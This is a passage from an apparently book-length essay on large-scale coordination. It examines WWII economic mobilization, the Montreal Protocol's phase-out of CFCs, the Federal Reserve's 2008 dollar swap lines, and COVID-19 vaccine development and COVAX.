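Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the plan came too late to cause the American production boom, though many historians have credited it with doing so. Munitions output had already more than quadrupled between 1941 and 1942, and by the time the plan was fully in force the government was beginning to cut production back. Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that output took off when it did because factories take time to build, and that firms did much of the coordinating themselves through the market. They compare the boom to the California gold rush of 1849. The dates support them, although the plan may have prevented shortages that would have held output down later. If they are right, the government steered the economy mainly by deciding what it wanted, paying well for it and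 forbidding some of the alternatives, rather than by directing every ton of steel.

### Coupons, taxes, bonds and the draft

Another agency, the Office of Price Administration, set maximum prices and issued ration coupons for goods such as sugar, coffee, meat, petrol and tyres. A buyer needed both money and coupons, so the rich could not legally buy up the supply. The government rationed petrol nationwide mainly to save rubber, because Japan had captured the plantations that supplied about nine-tenths of America's natural rubber.

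The American income tax had been a tax on the well-off, paid by about 4 million people in 1939. By 1945 more than 40 million paid it, and employers deducted it from their wages. Taxes still covered less than half of federal spending, and the government borrowed most of the rest. Some 85 million Americans bought war bonds, which also left them less to spend when goods were scarce. Banks and other institutions bought most of the debt, and the Federal Reserve kept the interest on it low.

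About 16 million Americans served in the armed forces, and the government conscripted 10 million of them. Higgs (1992), in *Wartime Prosperity?*, adds that many of the others volunteered only to avoid being drafted into the infantry. But unlike its main allies, the United States never ordered civilians to work in particular factories.

### Britain and the Soviet Union

Britain had rearmed cautiously. Until March 1938 its defence programme was not supposed to interfere with normal trade, and that year it spent 7% of its national income on defence. But officials had studied the shortages of the First World War, and Harrison (2019), in *World War II*, lists plans from 1936 to appoint a food controller and to control each foodstuff. In May 1940, as France was collapsing, Parliament took one day to give the government power over all persons and property. From December 1941 the government could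 conscript unmarried women in their twenties.

Committees of ministers and officials then shared out workers, materials and shipping. They had to avoid taking too many people into the armed forces as well as too few. Harrison estimates that Britain needed roughly one defence worker and two other civilian workers for each soldier. In March 1941, Churchill limited the army to two million. By 1943, 45% of British workers were in uniform or in war-related industries, compared with 35% in the United States and 54% in the Soviet Union.

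The Soviet government moved more than 1,500 large factories east, away from the German advance. Stalin gave individual members of his war cabinet nearly unlimited authority over tanks, aircraft or railways. Many people further down didn't wait for orders, and some moved their factories without Moscow's permission. These efforts saved the arms industry, but by the end of 1941 the country was severely short of coal, steel, electricity, transport and food. Harrison thinks it could not have kept up its 1942 effort for more than a year. It recovered by limiting recruitment, restoring heavy industry and drawing on Allied supplies.

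### Why richer countries mobilized more

Harrison compared countries in both world wars and found that richer ones generally shifted more of their output to the war and put more of their people in the armed forces. In one of his equations, fitted to fourteen cases, doubling a country's income per head goes with shifting about 19 more percentage points of output to the government or the military in the first full year of war.

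He traces the weakness of poor countries mainly to farming. Most of their people worked on small farms that produced little more than the family needed. In wartime, the army took young men and horses, and the few factories switched to weapons. Peasants then had little to buy, so they sold less food and ate or hid the rest. Food prices rose in the towns, and governments often responded by holding down what they paid farmers, who then sold even less. Workers could go hungry even when the country had enough food, as happened in Russia before the revolution of 1917. In Britain and the United States, by contrast, governments paid farmers more, and farmers grew more.

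The Soviet Union was among the poorest of the great powers in the Second World War, yet it mobilized faster than any of the others. Harrison argues that it could do this because Stalin had forced the peasants onto collective farms, so they could no longer withhold their food. The army and the war workers ate first, and the peasants got what was left.

This explanation is plausible, but Harrison's statistics can't test it. His equation includes a separate term for the Soviet wartime system, and because that term applies to just one of the fourteen cases, it makes the equation fit that case perfectly. A similar equation explains 82% of the variation with the term and 43% without it, and without it income has no statistically clear effect. The rule about rich and poor countries is therefore based on a small number of market economies, though the histories of peasant economies separately support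 the account of how they broke down.

Lost imports were the main problem for Italy and Japan. Italy never put more than 23% of its output into the war. Japan still put in only 33% in 1942, when it was fighting the United States and Britain, and its economy was close to collapse by the time the share reached 76%. Greater determination to win would not have replaced the oil that Allied submarines had sunk. A society's reserve capacity depends partly on how much it produces beyond what its people need to live, and on whether its officials can find and move the surplus. Harrison doubts that any country before 1914 could have devoted half its income to a war.

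### What it cost

Using a more realistic price index than the official one, Higgs finds that American consumption per person fell by more than 6% between 1941 and 1943 and had not fully recovered by 1945. It then jumped by 18% in 1946. Many Americans remembered the war as a time of prosperity, and official figures show consumer spending rising slightly, but Higgs argues that the figures mislead because price controls hid inflation, goods got worse or disappeared, and people spent hours queuing. Private investment fell by 64% between 1941 and 1943. Unemployment disappeared, but between 1940 and 1944 the armed forces took in at least 146 people for every drop of 100 in the number of unemployed.

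Higgs also calculates that output excluding military spending fell by 14% from 1941 to 1943. This figure depends on treating every tank and bomber as a cost of protecting the economy rather than as part of what it produced. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounts, thought winning a war for survival should temporarily count as a purpose in itself. The fall in private consumption doesn't depend on how weapons are counted.

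The economist Alexander Field makes a different criticism in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022). He argues that productivity in American manufacturing, the output from a given amount of labour and equipment, fell during the war. Firms that were good at making cars had to learn to make bombers. Shortages held up production, and managers hoarded materials in case they ran out. A workforce that made $100 worth of cars an hour might start out making $40 worth of bombers an hour and learn to make $80 worth. Its output of bombers would have doubled, but it would still be less productive than before the switch. Much of what such workers learned was of little use after 1945.

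Field's and Higgs's results both depend on how one values weapons that had no ordinary market price. But neither critic denies that the United States redirected its economy. Higgs accepts that the controls worked, in that the country produced what the authorities demanded. If he is right that consumption fell, the war is stronger evidence of reserve capacity, because Americans gave up things they had been enjoying as well as putting idle factories to use.

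### What the war shows about reserve capacity

Nobody could have predicted the American war effort of 1943 from the budget of 1939. German and Japanese leaders had every reason to estimate it correctly, yet they did not expect their enemies to mobilize so vigorously. So a society can have a very large unused capacity that even attentive rivals fail to see, and the optimists about latent control are right on this point.

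But the war mostly showed the capacity of individual states, which they used against each other. The Allies built about 300,000 combat aircraft between 1942 and 1944, and the Axis about 115,000. If both sides had built a tenth as many, the Allies would still have outproduced the Axis by 2.6 to 1. Each government decided how many aircraft to build, but nobody chose the combined total or the war's more than 60 million deaths.

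Governments that failed to arm also risked conquest, so rivalry would probably have produced much of this effort regardless of humanity's capacity for joint action. They still had choices. In late May 1940 British ministers debated whether to explore peace terms and decided to fight on, and the United States began to arm Britain while still at peace. Governments also compelled people to contribute, through conscription and, in Germany and the Soviet Union, forced labour on a huge scale. Many of those who took part had no say. Britain's colonies had nearly ten times its population, and the British viceroy declared India at war without consulting India's elected politicians.

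Governments also waited for a visible enemy before mobilizing. Rearming in 1936 would have protected Britain at lower cost than rearming in 1940, but the large increases came only after Germany began taking over other countries. American military spending was still only 2% of output in 1940, the year Germany conquered France. It rose to 11% in 1941, mostly before Pearl Harbor, so the United States began arming without an attack on its own territory, although it took one to bring the country into the war.

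### Sharing among allies

Cooperation among the Allies is better evidence of control by a coalition. Under the Lend-Lease Act of March 1941, the United States gave its allies weapons, food and machinery, mostly without asking for payment. The aid accounted for about 15% of American military spending. By 1944 almost 40% of Britain's armaments came from overseas, and American trucks and tinned food helped the Red Army pursue the retreating Germans.

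Accounting for these transfers changes the ranking of the countries' war efforts. Both the United States and the countries it supplied, Britain and the Soviet Union, counted American supplies in their war spending. Harrison recalculated what each country contributed from its own resources, as a share of its national income after deducting wear on buildings and machines. In their peak years, the United States contributed 54%, Britain 47% and the Soviet Union 66%.

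In January 1942 Roosevelt and Churchill set up combined boards to share out raw materials, shipping and munitions, and later added boards for production and food. British and American officials compared what each country needed and recommended who should get what. The boards could not overrule either government, and the Soviet Union was not a member. Even so, the Allies shared far more than the Axis powers, each of which relied largely on its own conquests.

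The United States had strong reasons not to free-ride on its allies. From June 1941 to January 1944, Soviet forces faced at least 90% of Germany's frontline ground troops, so trucks sent to the Red Army served American aims directly and probably saved American lives. Washington could also approve most of the aid alone, without a treaty that dozens of countries had to ratify. Much of the reason to share disappeared when the enemy was defeated. President Harry Truman ended Lend-Lease within days of Japan's surrender announcement in August 1945, although Britain was nearly bankrupt.

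### A war effort against climate change

In 2016 the American writer Bill McKibben argued in "A World at War" that the United States should build solar panels and wind turbines the way it once built tanks and bombers. The Democratic Party's platform that year promised a mobilization against climate change "on a scale not seen since World War II."

The war is a useful comparison for judging whether a rich economy could physically make a large shift to clean energy. Between 1941 and 1943 the United States shifted an extra 31% of its output to the war. Putting a further 5% of output into clean energy would be a shift about a sixth as large. The halt to car production also shows that a government can shut down a major consumer industry within weeks and keep its factories and workers busy.

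Other conditions were more favourable in 1942 than they are for climate policy. The country had millions of unemployed people available, whereas an economy near full employment would have to take more workers from other jobs. The government also bought the weapons itself and could decide how to use them. Clean energy requires millions of households and firms to replace their boilers, vehicles and furnaces, though a government could buy much of the equipment. People accepted rationing for a few years, expecting victory to end it, but an energy transition takes decades.

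In "Is wartime mobilisation a suitable policy model for rapid national climate mitigation?" (2013), Laurence Delina and Mark Diesendorf found useful lessons in how governments had raised money and moved workers, but saw the lack of democratic process as a serious limitation. Some wartime powers also outlasted the war, and a climate emergency would have no clear end date on which governments should give such powers up.

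War and climate change differ even more in the incentives they create for countries. A state that armed itself in 1940 kept much of the benefit, because it made itself more secure. A state that mobilized against climate change would face the free-rider problem, since other countries would benefit even if they did nothing.

The carmakers' experience suggests one way to reduce opposition at home. They were reluctant to convert to war production in 1941, while car sales were good. When the government stopped them from selling cars, it also gave them profitable war contracts, and public money paid for two-thirds of the country's investment in manufacturing plant and equipment from mid-1940 to mid-1945. Coal and oil companies would have much less reason to resist closure if a government offered them and their workers something comparable, but the government would have to find a product they could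 make and sell.

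## When a few governments and firms are enough: ozone and the 2008 financial crisis

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and pushed the spray out of aerosol cans, but they were also destroying the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to restrict CFCs, and later to ban them. The companies that made CFCs had another product to sell, and most people hardly noticed the change because their next refrigerator worked just as well with a different gas.

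This was elite coordination, in which a small number of governments, firms or officials settle the response. Mass mobilization, such as the American war effort, needs the labour, money or compliance of most of the population.

| | American war effort | Ozone treaty of 1987 | Dollar loans between central banks, 2007–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | 16 million people in the armed forces, over 40 million taxpayers and much of industry | 24 governments at first, and a small number of chemical companies | 15 central banks |
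| Cost | About two-fifths of national output a year at the peak | For the United States, an estimated $21 billion over several decades, or under $90 per person | None in the end, because the borrowers repaid |
| Speed | Two years from Pearl Harbor to peak production | 15 months from signing to taking effect | Days |
| Whose consent | Congress, and millions of people who could go to prison for refusing | Governments, and legislatures such as the US Senate | A committee of the Federal Reserve, and each foreign central bank |

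A small group can agree quickly and its members can watch each other, but each member matters more. A war effort survives if one taxpayer in a thousand cheats, but an agreement on CFCs would have achieved far less without the United States, which used nearly a third of them.

### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they hardly react with anything, but for the same reason nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, hypothesized in the journal Nature that the gases therefore drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone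 molecules this way.

Nobody had yet observed such a loss. DuPont, an American company and the largest maker of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. Many Americans gave up aerosol sprays without waiting for that evidence. The United States banned CFCs from most sprays in 1978, and Canada and Sweden also had bans. Companies then promoted CFCs for air conditioning and refrigeration to make up for the lost sales, according to the University of Delaware's *Initial Response by Industry*.

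In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research but set no limits. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. Nobody had predicted such a large loss. A NASA satellite had also recorded it, but the software that processed the data had marked such low readings as probable errors.

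Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Rich countries were to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the century, while poorer countries got ten more years. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, recalls in *Contrasting approaches* (1999) that only 24 countries signed the treaty at first, but 168 had ratified it twelve years later. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

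Halving the use of CFCs would not have saved the ozone layer, so governments kept tightening the treaty.

| Meeting | Main change |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Rich countries to stop using CFCs by 2000, and to pay into a fund for poorer ones |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | The deadline for CFCs moved to 1996, with first limits on the pesticide methyl bromide and on HCFCs, a milder substitute for CFCs |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs to go about ten years sooner |
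| Kigali, 2016 | Large cuts in HFCs, a later substitute that spares the ozone layer but warms the climate |

The treaty allows a two-thirds majority, if it includes enough of the main users, to speed up the cuts for chemicals already on its list, and the decision binds every member. Members have always agreed without such a vote, but they know that, unlike at the climate talks, one holdout cannot block them.

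### What each country stood to gain

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated how much the treaty would cost Americans and how much it would save them. Scott Barrett used the EPA's figures to explain why the treaty worked, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein built on them in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The amounts are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | The United States cuts alone | All members cut |
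|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | 1,363 | 3,575 |
| Cost to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | 1,342 | 3,554 |

If the United States had acted alone, it would have gained $65 for every dollar it spent. It also had almost no reason to leave the work to others. Staying out would have saved it $21 billion, so it would have been worthwhile only if the other countries' cuts had brought it at least $3,554 billion of the $3,575 billion benefit, or 99.4%. That was hardly possible, because the United States used so large a share of the world's CFCs.

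Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths, many of them among people not yet born, so the total depends heavily on the value placed on those lives. But the EPA would have had to overstate the benefit by a factor of 65 for acting alone to cost more than it was worth.

Other countries had weaker reasons to act. Skin cancer is much rarer among people with dark skin, and India and China wanted cheap refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people who had none. Sunstein points out that no country could solve the problem alone, and that growth in CFC use elsewhere could eventually have undone the American cuts. Barrett (1999) compares such problems to a prisoner's dilemma.

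The treaty changed those incentives through trade. Members stopped trading CFCs with non-members, and later stopped importing goods from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, called this use of trade restrictions novel. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argued that the restrictions created a tipping point, after which each country wanted to join because the others had.

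The 100 identical countries of the climate example show how this works. Each of them loses 1.5 units by making its own cut. Now suppose that members refuse to trade with non-members, and that losing trade with one country costs 0.05 units. If *m* of the other 99 countries have joined, a country that joins loses trade with the 99 − *m* outsiders, and a country that stays out loses trade with the *m* members. Joining is cheaper when

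1.5 + 0.05(99 − *m*) < 0.05*m*

which is true once *m* reaches 65.

| Other countries that have joined | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.45 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| 65 | 3.20 | 3.25 |
| 99 | 1.50 | 4.95 |

Only three of these countries would make a lasting treaty without the trade rule, but with it all 100 will stay in once enough have joined, leaving no outsiders to punish. Getting enough countries to join is the hard part, because nobody wants to be one of only twenty members. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

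Trade penalties alone might have pressured poorer countries into joining, but they would have made those countries pay for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. India and China stayed out until the London meeting set up the fund, which covers the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. In November 2026, members meeting in Kigali gave it $695 million for the next three years, including $360 million in new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The new money works out at about ten cents a year for each person in the countries that pay.

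All of this would have been much harder without substitutes. DuPont wrote in its *Position statement on the chlorofluorocarbon/ozone/greenhouse issues* (1986) that it could introduce alternatives in volume in about five years if it had the necessary incentives. In a January 2024 article for Project Syndicate, Barrett and his co-authors still recommended the Montreal model, calling for narrower, binding climate agreements enforced through trade.

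### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. The ozone layer will take much longer to recover, because some CFCs stay in the air for more than a century. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), which UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) sponsor, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 on average over the rest of the world. The full report of the 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

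Weather affects the size of the ozone hole, so a single year is a poor guide to the long-term trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole. NOAA's scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover this century, and estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine had been at its 2000 levels.

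It is harder to say what would have happened without the treaty. Laura Revell, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, says in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) that almost the entire layer would have been gone by the middle of this century. A NASA simulation from 2009, in which production grew by 3% a year, put the loss at about two-thirds by 2065. Both estimates assume that nobody would have stopped production from growing. The United States had so much to gain by acting alone that it would probably have cut its own use anyway. The treaty therefore deserves credit for somewhat less than the whole difference, but it still easily passes the test of the foregone conclusion.

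Some of the remaining problems come from exemptions. The treaty lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% would leak. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that these leaks are delaying recovery, and that the delay will be about seven years if they continue.

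Cheating is the other problem. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although no country admitted to making it. Researchers traced at least half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell substantially. The 2022 assessment could not establish whether all of the unexpected emissions had stopped, because the monitoring network has too many gaps. At Kigali in 2026, members could not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

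### The ozone hole or DuPont's profits?

Benedick wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators had left the Antarctic hole out of their discussions because scientists had not yet explained it. He disagreed with people who put the hole at the centre of the ozone story and tell it as a triumph of public alarm. An expedition that flew research aircraft into the hole confirmed that chlorine was to blame, but it announced its findings two weeks after the signing. The hole may have frightened politicians and voters before then, but scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it.

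The science clearly influenced DuPont a few months later. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, above the cities where most of DuPont's customers lived. Nine days later the company announced that it would phase out CFCs. *DuPont's Choice* (2026), from the business school INSEAD, credits that decision with speeding up the change across the industry.

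*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) looks at DuPont's interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international limits offered DuPont and a few other producers a chance at better markets for new chemicals. A cap on the supply of CFCs would also raise their price while they were still sold. "This is an industry where you make money at the beginning and the end," a DuPont manager explained in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*.

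But the new chemicals cost several times as much as CFCs, so they offered little profit unless governments took CFCs off the market. DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely, and took it up again in 1986, when they seemed likely. By then an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had sued the EPA and won a timetable for deciding on regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe therefore cite the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation as well as the company's interests. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, likewise describes firms that first opposed a binding agreement and later helped it succeed.

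Methyl bromide is a rough test, because it also threatened the ozone layer and came under the same treaty. American strawberry and tomato growers used it to sterilise soil and had no equally cheap alternative. Rich countries were due to stop using it in 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions that year for more than a third of its earlier use, and smaller ones for another decade. The sociologist Brian Gareau compares the two cases in a *critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* and concludes that such agreements can suffer serious setbacks when powerful countries see no obvious economic gain.

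So alarm about the ozone layer was not enough to get rid of a chemical that an American industry wanted to keep. Industry's interests were not enough either, since DuPont's interest in substitutes rose and fell with the threat of regulation. DuPont's change of mind made the treaty cheaper and faster, but the company changed its mind partly because of lawyers, regulators and people who had stopped buying spray cans.

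### Dollars for the world's banks

The response to the 2008 financial crisis required even fewer people to agree. European banks had bought American mortgage investments with dollars borrowed for a few weeks at a time. When lenders stopped renewing those loans, the banks needed dollars at once, but their central banks could only create euros, pounds or francs.

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, dealt with this through swap lines. Suppose a euro is worth $1.40. The European Central Bank gives the Federal Reserve €10 billion and receives $14 billion, which it lends to banks in the euro area. On an agreed date it returns the dollars with interest and gets its euros back at the original exchange rate, even if the market rate has changed. If a bank fails to repay, the European Central Bank bears the loss, as the Federal Reserve's *Central Bank Liquidity Swap Lines* explains.

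The Federal Reserve opened its first two swap lines, with the European and Swiss central banks, in December 2007. On 18 September 2008, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, six central banks announced joint measures at three in the morning, New York time. The Federal Reserve added $180 billion to its lines that day (Federal Reserve, 2008). By the end of October it had lines with 14 central banks, and the amount outstanding peaked at $583 billion in December, according to *Federal Reserve Financial Crisis Response* (2016). The borrowers repaid everything, and the lines closed in February 2010. A smaller set of lines has been permanent since 2013.

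The Federal Reserve also chose who got the dollars. Brookings (2018) describes how Fed officials debated a request from Mexico, since the nine lines they had already approved were all with advanced economies. They worried about taking over the work of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which normally lends to countries in trouble. They approved lines for Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore. Iceland had asked for a line but did not get one, and its three largest banks collapsed that October.

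Rescuing the banks themselves required public money, which elected politicians had to approve. On 29 September the US House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue fund by 228 votes to 205, after huge numbers of voters had complained to its members. Share prices fell by about 9% that day, and four days later the House approved an amended version. The Treasury then called in the heads of nine large banks and told them to accept a combined $125 billion of government capital. Britain put £37 billion into three banks in the same week.

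In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that produce about 85% of the world's output, met in London. They promised $1.1 trillion for the IMF, other international lenders and trade finance, including enough to triple the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion. They also pledged to avoid new trade barriers. They estimated that their governments' extra spending and tax cuts would total $5 trillion by the end of 2010, though most of that was already under way before they met.

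### Steering, or protecting what was there?

The officials probably changed the course of events. The economists Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke found that world trade and industrial output fell at least as fast in the first year of this crisis as they did after 1929. But output began to recover within about a year, whereas in the Depression it kept falling for three years. Central banks and governments responded very differently in the two crises, although that was not the only difference between them.

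The officials chose to keep an existing system running. That can still count as steering. The ozone treaty also aimed to restore an earlier state, and Pettit's herdsman only returns his animals to the path. It matters more who set the target, and nobody asked the people of Iceland, or the Americans who lost their jobs as unemployment rose to 10%, whether saving the banks in this way was the right goal. The Federal Reserve also had its own reasons to help foreigners, since banks desperate for dollars would have sold American assets and pushed up American interest rates. Like the United States in the ozone case, it gained by acting whatever others did, so its help is weak evidence that countries can overcome a collective action problem.

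American voters had some latent control over the Federal Reserve, because it ran the swap lines under a law that Congress had passed and could amend. In 2010 Congress forced it to publish the details of its emergency lending. According to *The Federal Reserve's dollar swap lines*, these showed that much of the help had gone to foreign banks, especially European ones. Americans learned these details more than a year after the worst of the crisis was over. Congress also restricted emergency loans to individual firms, but it left the swap lines alone.

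One test of public power is whether the same thing would have happened if the public had been unable to make trouble. The swap lines almost certainly would have, because they needed only a few dozen officials who trusted each other and a currency that everybody wanted. The ozone treaty is a less clear case, because DuPont came to support it under the threat of regulation, and that threat came partly from consumers, campaigners and courts. Both problems were solved, but only the ozone case is evidence that the public had any power over the people making the decisions. A safety agreement among a few AI companies could work as well as the swap lines did and still leave everyone else with no way to insist on one.

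## What the COVID-19 pandemic showed about worldwide coordination

No small group could stop an airborne virus the way fifteen central banks could relieve a shortage of dollars. When COVID-19 appeared, scientists had to find a vaccine, and governments had to keep billions of people apart and share out doses that each country wanted first.

*World health statistics 2026* (2026), the annual report of the World Health Organization (WHO), puts excess deaths between 2020 and 2023 at 22.1 million. Excess deaths are deaths beyond the number expected from earlier trends, so they include people who died of COVID-19 without being tested and those who died because the pandemic had disrupted their care. Countries reported only 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19. The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths, although vaccines were already in use when the year began.

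### A vaccine in 326 days

One of the most useful acts of cooperation in the pandemic, the release of the virus's genome, depended on a scientist who was willing to displease his own government. Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai finished sequencing the genome on 5 January 2020. The Chinese government had restricted what laboratories could publish, and the sequence stayed private until 11 January, when Zhang let an Australian colleague, Edward Holmes, post it on a public website. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for "rectification".

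The American company Moderna and government scientists settled the design of their vaccine within two days of the genome's release, and a volunteer received the first dose in March. On 2 December, 326 days after the release, Britain authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech. The mumps vaccine, which held the previous record, had taken about four years. China and Russia had begun giving people their own vaccines earlier, before the final trials were complete.

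Scientists had spent decades on the underlying technology, and about 44,000 people volunteered for the Pfizer trial alone. Governments also ordered doses and paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Companies and states wanted to be first, so rivalry would probably have produced a vaccine quickly even if nobody had cared about the rest of the world. Zhang's release of the genome is better evidence of cooperation, since it gave his competitors everything they needed to start.

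Vaccines certainly changed the course of the pandemic. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, fitted an epidemic model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and then reran it without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year based on official death counts, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths.

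Both estimates assume that people would have mixed just as much without vaccines. Many countries relaxed restrictions because they had vaccinated people, and would presumably have kept them longer otherwise, so vaccines probably replaced some lockdowns as well as preventing deaths. The higher estimate also starts from about 18 million excess deaths by December 2021, while WHO estimated 14.9 million for 2020 and 2021 (China Daily, 2023). But even half of the lower estimate would be more than seven million lives saved.

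### Paying people to stay apart

Unlike wartime governments, which had put idle people to work, governments in 2020 paid people to stop working. By early April about half of humanity was under an order or a request to stay at home. Britain paid 80% of the wages of furloughed employees, up to £2,500 a month. The IMF calculated that by the autumn of 2021 governments had provided about $17 trillion in extra spending, tax relief, loans and guarantees, roughly a fifth of what the world produces in a year. Rich countries could afford far more of this than poor ones. Governments often acted under emergency laws, and some governments abused those laws.

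But many people saw the danger and stayed at home without being told to. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone-location data to compare American businesses in the same area but under different local rules. Customer visits fell by 60% in the spring of 2020, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall.

A response like this needs most of the population to take part. Suppose each infected person would infect 2.5 others if nobody took precautions. Preventing 60% of those infections would leave each infected person infecting one other (2.5 × 0.4 = 1), so people must prevent more than 60% for the epidemic to shrink. If they prevent 50%, each infected person still infects 1.25 others, and 1,000 infections become about 9,300 after ten rounds of transmission. If they prevent 65%, each infects 0.875 others, and 1,000 infections become about 260 over the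 same ten rounds. A modest difference in compliance can therefore determine whether an outbreak grows or dies out.

Staying at home during a pandemic is also a collective action problem. A healthy twenty-year-old who stays in mostly protects other people, and the police can't check every home. Like the pair in Ingham and Lovett's model, people have more reason to make the sacrifice if they expect others to make it too.

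This may be why trust seems to have mattered. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared infection rates in 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusting for conditions such as season, altitude, income and crowding. Higher trust in government and in other people was linked to fewer infections. Neither experts' scores of how well a country had prepared for a pandemic nor measures of its health system were linked to fewer infections. If the relationship with trust is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by about 40%.

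It is far from certain that trust itself reduced infections. Countries where people trust each other also tend to have less corruption and less inequality, and the adjustments left about 60% of the variation in infections unexplained. It is also unclear what trusting people did differently. Trust was associated with higher vaccination rates in richer countries, but it was already linked to fewer infections in the first ten months, before vaccines were available. People reduced their movements more in less corrupt countries, but Bollyky and colleagues report no similar link with trust.

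Other studies disagree about whether trust in fellow citizens is linked to fewer deaths. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found fewer deaths where social trust was higher. But *Fear of COVID-19 is associated with trust, subjective numeracy* cites a study of 127 countries that linked trust in society to more deaths, perhaps because trusting people wrongly assumed that anyone who was ill would stay at home. The same study linked trust in government to fewer deaths. So the evidence is stronger for trust in government, although Bollyky and colleagues estimate a smaller effect for it.

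Compliance had limits even where governments could enforce it harshly. China kept strict controls for almost three years. In November 2022 people in several cities protested against them, and the government dropped most of them within weeks. The protests may have hastened the decision, but the controls were also very expensive, and the Omicron variant was already spreading despite them.

### How COVAX was meant to work

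No government could expect to vaccinate its own people and then ignore the rest of the world, because new variants could arise anywhere and travel. In April 2020 WHO and two international vaccine bodies, Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, set up COVAX to buy vaccines for all countries together. The plan, which Gavi (2022) and *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines* describe, had five steps:

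1. Countries joined voluntarily. Richer ones would pay for their own doses, while donors would pay for those of 92 poorer countries and territories.
2. COVAX would use the combined money to order many different vaccines before anyone knew which would succeed. As a bulk buyer it could also negotiate lower prices.
3. When regulators approved a vaccine, COVAX would divide the doses among its members under a common formula.
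4. Each country would get enough for the 20% of its people at highest risk, such as health workers and the old.
5. The UN children's agency, UNICEF, would help to deliver the doses.

More than 190 countries and territories eventually joined COVAX. For most of them it was a kind of insurance, because a country that ordered only one vaccine risked choosing one that failed. But the richest countries could insure themselves. *More Pain, More Gain!* counts at least 45 advance purchase agreements that a few governments had signed with manufacturers, most before regulators had approved the vaccines. The table is based on the assumptions that each vaccine had a 20% chance of success, independent of the others, and that each agreement was for a different vaccine.

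| Buyer | Number of agreements | Chance that at least one vaccine works |
|---|---|---|
| A country with a single deal | 1 | 20% |
| Israel | 5 | 67% |
| United States or Britain | 9 | 87% |
| COVAX | 11 | 91% |

A country that could afford only one deal gained much by joining the pool. Joining would have raised the United States' or Britain's chance of getting a working vaccine by only 4 percentage points, and either country would have had to wait its turn with everybody else. Ten of COVAX's eleven vaccines won approval, so governments that had bought several as a precaution ended up with far more doses than they needed.

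### Where it broke

COVAX started with no money and had to raise funds while governments with cash were already signing contracts. Gavi says this put it several months behind. It was still raising money in June 2021, when pledges at a summit brought its funds for poorer countries to $9.6 billion, according to Health Policy Watch's *Gavi Summit Raises US $2.4 Billion More For COVAX Global Vaccine Facility*.

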